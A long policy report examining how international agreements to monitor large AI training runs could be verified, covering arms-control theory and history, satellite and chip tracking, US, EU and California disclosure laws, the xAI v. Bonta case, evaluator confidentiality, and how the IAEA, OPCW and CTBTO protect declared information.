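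With invented values of 10 for S, 40 for G, 0.5 for k and 5% for λ, the other side must have at least an 11% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If λ is 10%, the minimum rises to 28%. The faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch it. By the same logic, a country that could start a decisive training run within weeks would need closer monitoring than one that first had to build a cluster.

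If the other state can use its own spies and satellites to make τ high enough to deter cheating, the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which requires no cooperation in monitoring. Otherwise the first state has to reveal more about itself. This raises τ, but it also raises what the other state could gain from a conflict. At some level of openness, the other state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. If that happens before τ is high enough, no agreement is possible.

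In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would be in the same position as one that armed openly without an agreement. Neither state would therefore lose anything by signing, and both would save the cost of the race.

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman also show that without an agreement, a state stays closed to protect its position in a possible conflict, even when its rival knows for certain that the state is arming. A government's refusal to declare training runs is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding a forbidden one.

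### Three historical cases

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and Soviet Union in the Cold War. Together these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him and had already placed spies in inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

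Between the wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers quickly, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had dwindled, and it feared the consequences if other countries saw the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it. One of the countries it worried about was France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany. A declaration that reveals weakness can therefore discourage an ally as well as encourage an enemy.

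Cold War negotiations in 1964 to freeze the number of strategic weapons failed. Similar talks later produced SALT I, because satellites could by then be used to count missile silos without inspections. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because they were small and travelled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal, because doing so would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

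The second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, led to a treaty. American negotiators asked for access to only one production site and devised a sensor that would detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments signed knowing that some violations might go undetected.

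The cases fit the theory well, though Coe and Vaynman chose them, and some of the motives are open to dispute. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that no inspections could have proved that Iraq was not pursuing weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, established at modest cost that it was not. But the group worked under a military occupation, which no government would agree to as a method of inspection.

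The model also assumes that the other side finds out as soon as an attempt to arm succeeds. This is more realistic for a battleship than for an AI system, which a government could train and then keep inside one data centre. If success can stay secret, the other side can punish an attempt only if it detects it, so monitoring would have to be closer than the formula suggests.

### Civilian and military uses

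Training clusters are harder to monitor than missiles because one cluster can do both civilian and military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined 24 military technologies and found that two properties explain much of the difficulty of monitoring. One is how easily an observer can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how widely a technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets the monitoring would expose.

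| | Few other uses | Integrated throughout the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on limited access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and space weapons: agreement almost always fails |

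Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right cell the "dead zone", where a technology needs intrusive monitoring but also makes that monitoring dangerous. They acknowledge that politics and the balance of power also affect the outcome.

Daley places AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Outsiders can find a cluster of thousands of chips because it is a large industrial site that needs power, cooling and a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes at different times. In the table's terms, a large cluster's existence is easy to establish, but its use falls in or near the dead zone.

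### Daley's feedback loop

Daley accepts that satellites, sensors and automated analysis can let states verify more while intruding less, but argues that the same tools also improve spying. The argument concerns a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below that size, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, utilisation, network traffic and workload details. Software that can find an undeclared run in these records can also find signs of when a laboratory's next model is due. A state would also have to consider what a rival could learn from stored records years later, using better AI.

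Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears such inferences shares less data, making its rival less sure that the state is complying. Better analysis restores some of the rival's confidence, but it also makes it harder for the first state to tell how much it is revealing. The first state assumes the worst and resists further access, while its rival asks for more.

Domestic politics can speed up the cycle, because opponents of an agreement can point to any remaining uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Daley's example is the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept and did not come from seismologists, who could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries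 signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

The loop is a prediction, since no state has yet operated a compute-monitoring agreement. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests that governments can sometimes escape it by settling for less access than they first demanded. Daley also thinks better design could slow the loop by separating the evidence of compliance from everything else, which the article calls filterability.

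### A declaration used against its author

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can use what it learns to impose sanctions as well as to wage war. A US rule of November 2026 shows how a truthful declaration could help it do so. US law restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but some have used such chips remotely, in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, announced that the rule is intended to stop remote computing in third countries from being used to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

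The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips, anywhere in the world, must obtain a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. These include any company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there.

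The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, whether in one data centre or across several linked ones.

The rule allows a company to use computing power equivalent to 760 H100s without a licence. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. If a Chinese company declared a three-month run above 10²⁵ FLOP on American chips in Malaysia, the declaration would show that it had used at least four times the unlicensed limit.

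American officials could use the location to identify the data centre and its operator. The declaration could also affect suppliers, whose duty to obtain a licence depends on what they know. A supplier that had seen it would find it hard to claim ignorance when delivering the next batch of chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for one purpose and later used for another. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

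Owning the cluster would not protect the company either. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) had already told exporters to seek licences for advanced chips intended for companies headquartered in China, even for their operations abroad.

The company could avoid these risks by declaring nothing or leaving out the location. The rule therefore gives Chinese developers a reason to conceal their runs in third countries, which an international agreement would most need to cover because they are the hardest for both governments to track. The United States could promise not to use declarations to enforce its export controls, but this would help only if China believed the promise.

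### What states can already see

Governments also use satellites and intelligence agencies to watch one another. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that an agreement avoids the trade-off if each side can check it with its own satellites and sensors, which would collect the same information anyway.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building with such a small footprint. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

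The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers. They also warn that the figure holds only if nobody is hiding the site. If a state conceals its data centres, they cannot rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

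At the speed and utilisation used above, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Satellites should therefore be able to find any single, unconcealed site that can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months, which takes about 32,000 chips. They could easily miss a site that can complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in that time, which takes about 3,200. If governments adopt the lower threshold, they will depend much more on developers to declare their runs honestly. A developer could also evade detection by splitting a larger run among several small sites.

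Electricity use is another clue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) notes that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence, and so easier for states to share. But a 10-megawatt cluster is hard to distinguish from the many other steady consumers of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that level, and cryptocurrency mines draw power in much the same way.

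In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect power consumption to become less useful as evidence. A state could put AI chips in existing data centres, or run them from naval reactors, which generate tens to low hundreds of megawatts each. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues for three years, a 10-megawatt site will hold the equivalent of about 40,000 of today's H100s, enough for a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

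Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues propose that national authorities collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors and compare them with the declared clusters, while international inspectors check samples.

Open research by Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI located the buildings housing only 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could do more training in 90 days than all the declared runs in the first quarter of the example combined.

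### Declaring ownership and declaring use

A rival could thus estimate the 2 million chips in the example without any declaration, at least roughly, but would have much more trouble estimating the 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP of training. Sastry and colleagues observe that a regulator can learn only so much about what chips are doing from their location and ownership, since customers rent much of the capacity. A rival needs both figures to calculate that 60% of the country's compute goes to other work, and the declarations of runs provide the training figure, which it could not find for itself.

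Baker and colleagues also consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, but for a different reason. In their scheme, a declaration of use would include model weights, training data and code, protected by technology that lets an inspector test them without copying. These are a laboratory's most valuable secrets, and a thief could profit from them directly, whereas a list of data centres has no such immediate value to a competitor or an enemy.

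An enemy could still use the list to choose military targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite this risk, and that a state can deter attacks or shield its sites. Vaynman is less optimistic and argues that better monitoring cannot remove the danger when a site is vulnerable because its location is known, since inspectors cannot verify a site without knowing where it is.

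The nuclear precedent is most reassuring for sites that satellites would have found anyway, and less so for a cluster of 5,000 chips in an ordinary industrial building. The difference in sensitivity is also smaller for the declarations considered here than for those Baker and colleagues had in mind, because a declaration of compute, dates and data contains no weights or code. For a country whose companies train on American chips abroad, revealing the address of a data centre could do more damage than revealing the size of the run.

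## How do AI reporting laws protect what companies declare?

A developer that declares a training run relies on the law to keep the contents from its competitors. How well the law protects them depends on who receives the declaration, who else may see it, what becomes public and what happens after a leak. The table compares four schemes on these points.

| | Who receives it | Who else may see it | What is published | After a leak |
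|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US proposal, 2024** (never adopted) | Commerce Department | Anyone, if a senior official decides that secrecy harms national defence | Nothing by default | Fine or prison for an official who leaked on purpose |
| **EU AI Act** | European Commission's AI Office | National authorities, and some foreign regulators | A summary of the training data | Staff are bound to secrecy; the company can sue for damages |
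| **California, SB 53** | State Office of Emergency Services | Governor, legislature, other agencies | Safety documents, with redactions | The act's penalties are for developers |
| **California, AB 2013** | Nobody: developers publish on their own websites | Everyone | A summary of the training data | Does not arise |

### The American plan for quarterly reports

The US scheme came closest to requiring advance declarations. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The department's BIS, which also enforces the export rule on remote computing, sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reports that September in the Federal Register (2024).

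A company would have had to e-mail the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. It would also have had to report if it was acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about training plans, security and safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS thought at most 15 companies were above the thresholds.

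BIS would have learned of the hypothetical run from 1 March to 29 May through the notice due on 15 October, which covered plans up to 15 April. That is four and a half months before the run began and more than ten months before a launch in late August. Companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters after their last notice. If a confirmation had leaked, competitors would have learned that the company had no large run coming for at least six months.

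The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recognised that the information was "extremely sensitive" and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. Section 705(d) of the act, in the U.S. Code (2017), forbids the disclosure of information that the President deems confidential or that a company asks to keep confidential. BIS's *15 CFR Part 702* automatically treats every survey answer as confidential, so a company would not have had to prove that its compute figure was a trade secret.

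The protection had gaps, though. The Under Secretary who heads BIS could release an answer after deciding that withholding it was "contrary to the interest of the national defense", a test that did not include harm to the company. An official who wilfully disclosed an answer faced a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Prison might deter an official, but the fine is tiny compared with the $700 million cost of the invented run. Neither penalty applied if an official lost the file by accident, and the regulation included no compensation for the company.

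The regulation also restricted only the publication and disclosure of the answers, not BIS's own use of them. BIS conducts such surveys at the request of the armed forces and other agencies. It justified the AI reports largely by the need to get good models to the defence industry, and said the reports would help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of particular types of model. The cluster reports would have included locations, which are useful for enforcing export controls. The same officials might therefore have read a declaration as regulators, potential customers and enforcers of chip export controls.

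Three trade associations asked BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request government records, or at least to make clear whether it would. They were CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024), which represent technology and software companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). None of them asked BIS to drop the reports. FOIA already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so an explicit exemption would mainly have spared companies from arguing over each request.

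SIIA objected in particular to submitting reports by e-mail. Officials sometimes ask companies to send an encrypted attachment in one message and its password in another, which does not protect the file from someone who has broken into the inbox. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated system with strict access controls. Both SIIA and CCIA asked BIS to collect less information.

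The associations also wanted fewer reports. CCIA and SIIA suggested one or two a year, and the Chamber suggested one. They argued mainly that reporting was costly, because they thought BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year for each company was far too low. Fewer reports would also have meant fewer files to steal, but BIS would have learned of some runs only after they had ended. If companies reported only each January and covered the next six months, BIS would not have heard of a run from August to October until the following January, when the model might already be on sale.

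President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. Companies had answered the 2024 survey but never sent the quarterly notices, so nobody knows whether BIS could have kept the plans of every leading American developer secret.

### What the EU collects and publishes

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model reaches the act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or the developer learns that it will. The invented run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its second day, so the developer would have to notify the Commission by the middle of March. That is five months later than under the American proposal and about five months before the launch.

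Most of the detail goes into the Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the model's architecture and size, its training methods, the source and volume of its data, and the compute used. A competitor with this form could read the model's size directly instead of estimating it from the other entries.

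But the developer keeps the form and hands it over only at the request of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A hacker who broke into the Office would find only the forms it had requested, whereas BIS's inbox would have held every company's plans. Businesses that build products on a model, some of which may be competitors, can also request documentation. Annex XII of the act, which lists what they must receive, leaves out compute.

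The safety framework may be more revealing than the form. Developers who sign the Code give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of finalising it. The framework includes the company's forecast of when its models will pass the highest level of risk they have reached so far. A competitor could read this as a rough roadmap, including for models the company has not begun to train.

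Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it against cyberattack and must delete it once they no longer need it. The American trade associations had asked for much of this, and BIS's regulation did not require any data to be deleted.

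The article permits some disclosure. Authorities can exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Trade secrets also lose protection where EU law permits their disclosure, for example when a whistleblower exposes wrongdoing in the public interest.

Article 78 sets no fine or prison term for a leak. EU staff have a separate treaty duty of professional secrecy, which continues after they leave, and a company can sue the EU for damages. Neither would undo the harm if a former official joined a competitor and remembered when the company's next model was due. The company might also find it hard to prove in court how many sales it lost because a rival brought its own launch forward.

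The public sees much less. A developer must publish a summary of its training data on a template from the AI Office. According to the act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope and not technically detailed, to take account of trade secrets. The template has three ranges for the amount of text, and the highest is more than 10 trillion tokens. The developer in the earlier example would select the highest range whether it had used 20 trillion or 60 trillion tokens, so a competitor couldn't tell a model with 4.2 trillion active parameters from one with 1.4 trillion.

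The template requires more detail about websites. Large developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Publishers can use the list to check whether a company took their work, and competitors can use it to find sites worth scraping. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, so little is known yet about how the AI Office handles the information it receives.

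### California's two laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on publication. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies the power to check. The law has inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois.

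Under SB 53, large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. The company makes the first judgement about what counts as a trade secret, but it must keep the full text for five years, so the evidence still exists if the state challenges a redaction.

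Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal that a company has a strong model it has not released, but SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests. The Office may share them with other parts of the state or federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets. The law does not require a developer to announce a training run in advance or publish its compute, so it does little to help competitors predict a launch.

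AB 2013, California's training-data law, gives developers no confidential way to report. Since 1 January 2026, they have had to post a summary of their training data on their own websites before releasing a model to Californians. The law also covers models released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies. The required topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

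### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

On 29 December 2025 xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to have AB 2013 declared unconstitutional. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the company called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports claims under three amendments to the US Constitution. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its property without compensation and is too vague to follow.

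The property claim rests on American trade secret law, which protects information only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that published its data sources would lose that protection permanently, even if it later won its case. This is why xAI asked for an injunction, an order blocking enforcement while the case continues.

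Earlier decisions give each side some support. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep confidential. It found no right to compensation for data the company had submitted knowing that disclosure was possible. The decision would help a developer if a government published the developer's confidential declaration. It helps xAI less, because California promised no secrecy. xAI could still argue that it collected some of its data before the law existed.

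The privacy group S.T.O.P., which filed a brief supporting California, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. But ingredients can be trade secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to reveal the ingredients of each brand, because the law took their trade secrets without compensation. The comparison therefore supports AB 2013 only if the summaries it requires are much less specific than a recipe. California's lawyers argue that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

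The summaries published so far support California on this point. OpenAI's lists broad categories such as public material, data from partnerships and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. A competitor would have guessed most of that, and it does little to help an illustrator find out whether a model trained on their drawings. Adding enough detail to make a summary useful to the public might also reveal something to rivals. At the appeal hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California's lawyer on how much information the state could demand.

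The free-speech claim depends on how strictly the court examines the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California wants the looser test for factual information about products. On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI an injunction, finding that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applying an intermediate test. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the ruling requires specific evidence of harm to trade secrets, not general allegations. Courts can hear such evidence under seal, so a company need not publish a secret to defend it.

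xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law for now, and the district court has paused its own proceedings until the Ninth Circuit decides.

The ruling could still affect other laws. A Lawfare article argues that the choice of test may shape how courts judge other disclosure requirements for AI companies, and lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling could undo laws already in force. The parts of SB 53 that require publication would be an obvious target. A confidential report to a regulator should be easier to defend because it doesn't destroy a trade secret, so a victory for xAI might push legislators towards confidential declarations.

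Supporters of California's law think this would be a loss. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about how their systems work, and that disclosure laws let people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. In a brief summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its training data, which may contain personal information, illegal material or the answers to the tests used to measure it. A regulator with a confidential file could check for some of these problems, but outside researchers could not.

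### The unpublished American review rules

In 2026 the US government kept secret both what companies submitted and the rules for reviewing their models. An executive order in June required officials to write a voluntary framework for examining powerful models before release. They finished it by 1 August and previewed it to selected technology companies. On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

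*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. The coalition, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview of the framework. A company that has read the rules can prepare its tests in advance and schedule the right amount of time before a launch. It could also use the length of a review to guess when a rival will release its model.

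The government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework. If it published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and details of how it tests for cyberattack skills could help attackers. These reasons don't apply to a description of who must do what by when. Publishing that description also wouldn't reveal any company's trade secrets, the usual justification for secrecy in reporting laws.

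The coalition also warns that a lack of accountability would probably lead to "a loss of public trust", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Semafor also reports that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. If that happened, other governments would have to rely on results obtained under rules they might not be able to read.

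### What outside evaluators can publish

Leading developers have proposed a compromise in which outside evaluators see confidential information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so the company offers evaluators access to it instead of publishing it. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

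Evaluators have secrets of their own, such as test questions that a developer must not see in advance, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position*. METR also has to keep each developer's information from the others. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest reserved for matters such as unreleased models and the timing of their evaluations. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its models by codenames.

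Developers have still wanted more control over evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory could carry its secrets to another. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Another source told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require the information a laboratory most wants to protect.

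METR's first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasoning.

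The redactions did not stop METR from criticising the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could also reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It had this right under an agreement with Anthropic, which had invited METR voluntarily.

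A reporting law could give the public a similar right. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS could have learned of a dangerous run and done nothing without anyone outside the government finding out. An independent reviewer with access to the files could have reported that failure without naming the company or its launch date. The proposal did not provide for such a reviewer or require BIS to publish even the number of companies that had reported.

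## How do international inspection bodies keep declarations confidential?

Governments that declared training runs to an international body would be sharing information with an organisation whose members compete with one another. Three existing organisations face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives declarations of nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives declarations of chemicals and the plants that make them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) collects readings from a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions. The three differ most in how much their members learn about one another.

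| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is confidential** | Everything the agency learns from declarations and inspections | Mainly what the declaring state marks, at one of three levels | Data are mostly closed to the public but open to members |
| **Which staff can read it** | Those who need it for their inspection work | Those whose job descriptions allow it | Analysts at the data centre |
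| **What other members see** | The Director General's reports, with most detail on problem cases | The annual declarations of every member | All the monitoring data |
| **After a leak by staff** | Internal discipline | Discipline, lost benefits and, in serious cases, possible prosecution | Members already have the data |

### Nuclear declarations

A company that runs a nuclear plant reports to its own government, which reports to the IAEA. One of the most detailed reports is the physical inventory listing. It itemises all the nuclear material at a site by type, quantity, location and form (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

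The IAEA's duty of secrecy comes from the standard agreement it has signed with most countries since the 1970s. IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements* requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and other confidential information. The agency may not share what it learns with any state, organisation or person, except staff who need it for inspections and its 35-country Board of Governors. The Board may receive only what the agency's duties require. The agency may publish summary figures only if the Board approves and the country concerned consents.

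The rule covers everything the agency learns, so a country doesn't have to mark individual figures as secret. Under older rules, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, the Director General decided which staff could receive a secret. The standard agreement sets no penalty for a leak and leaves discipline to the agency.

A country can also keep its most sensitive plant designs at home, provided that inspectors can examine them there whenever they need to. In the United States, a company can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to send a document abroad. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA. An AI developer could ask for the same treatment for its data description. Inspectors would read it in a locked room at the developer's office, so there would be no copy at the inspection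 body's headquarters to steal, though the inspectors would still remember what they had read.

Other governments see little of a country's declarations as long as the agency is satisfied with them. If it isn't, the Director General describes the problem in a report to members, sometimes giving quantities in kilograms. Countries therefore have a reason to settle the agency's questions early.

### Chemical declarations

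The OPCW lets each country classify what it declares as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, depending on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give to someone else, including a commercial firm. The policy that OPCW members adopted (OPCW, 2017) gives general information about a plant's costs as an example of Protected material, and a list of the plant's customers and the quantities each one buys as an example of Highly Protected material.

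Even the highest classification level does not keep a declaration from other governments. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organisation to send each of the convention's 193 members the initial and annual declarations of all the others, so that each can judge whether the rest are complying. The level only determines how carefully recipients must handle them. For some of the more dangerous industrial chemicals, the declarations include what a plant expects to make in the coming year. Under the same rule, 193 governments would know about the invented March run before it began.

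The OPCW is stricter with its own staff. Each employee's job description specifies what confidential information they may see, and a government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to information about its territory. Employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. Where it can, the organisation stores information in a form that does not identify the plant it describes.

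The OPCW's Director-General must investigate a leak when there is enough evidence of a violation or when a member state alleges a breach. Serving staff face discipline. Former staff can receive a written censure, lose financial benefits and be banned from working for the OPCW again. In serious cases the Director-General can waive an employee's legal immunity so that a national court can try the case.

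A company whose plans leaked would get little from this procedure. Under the Annex, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, whereas a company can sue the EU for damages. Disputes between a member state and the OPCW go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, who serve in a personal capacity. The commission tries mediation first and, if that fails, writes a non-binding report. Only two states that agree beforehand to arbitration can obtain a binding decision. A company cannot bring a case itself and would have to persuade its government to do so. The OPCW's list of commissioners for 2023 to 2025 includes citizens of Britain, China, Iran and Russia, so a citizen of a rival state might help settle an American developer's case.

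### Test-ban data

The CTBTO avoids most of these rules by giving all its members equal access to its data. Its network, designed to have 337 facilities, measures seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. Members decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, but the network already operates and has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

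Members can accept this openness because a recording of an earthquake or explosion contains no trade secrets. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes a similar network for AI that would gather power-grid data, records of chip exports, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteer.

Members could probably share export records and national electricity figures without much harm. Cloud-use patterns are closer to the customer list that the OPCW treats as Highly Protected, because they could show which developer had just rented 100,000 chips. An AI network could therefore share only some of its data as openly as the CTBTO does.

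### Managed access

Inspectors who visit a site to check a declaration may see much more than the declaration contains. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspected country can then remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals listed in the convention, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. If the country refuses access to something, it must try to show in another way that it is complying.

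Under the OPCW policy, even the dust on an inspector's clothes counts as information, since a laboratory could analyse it. Inspectors may have to change clothes, clean their equipment or leave it behind. They are not allowed to record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance.

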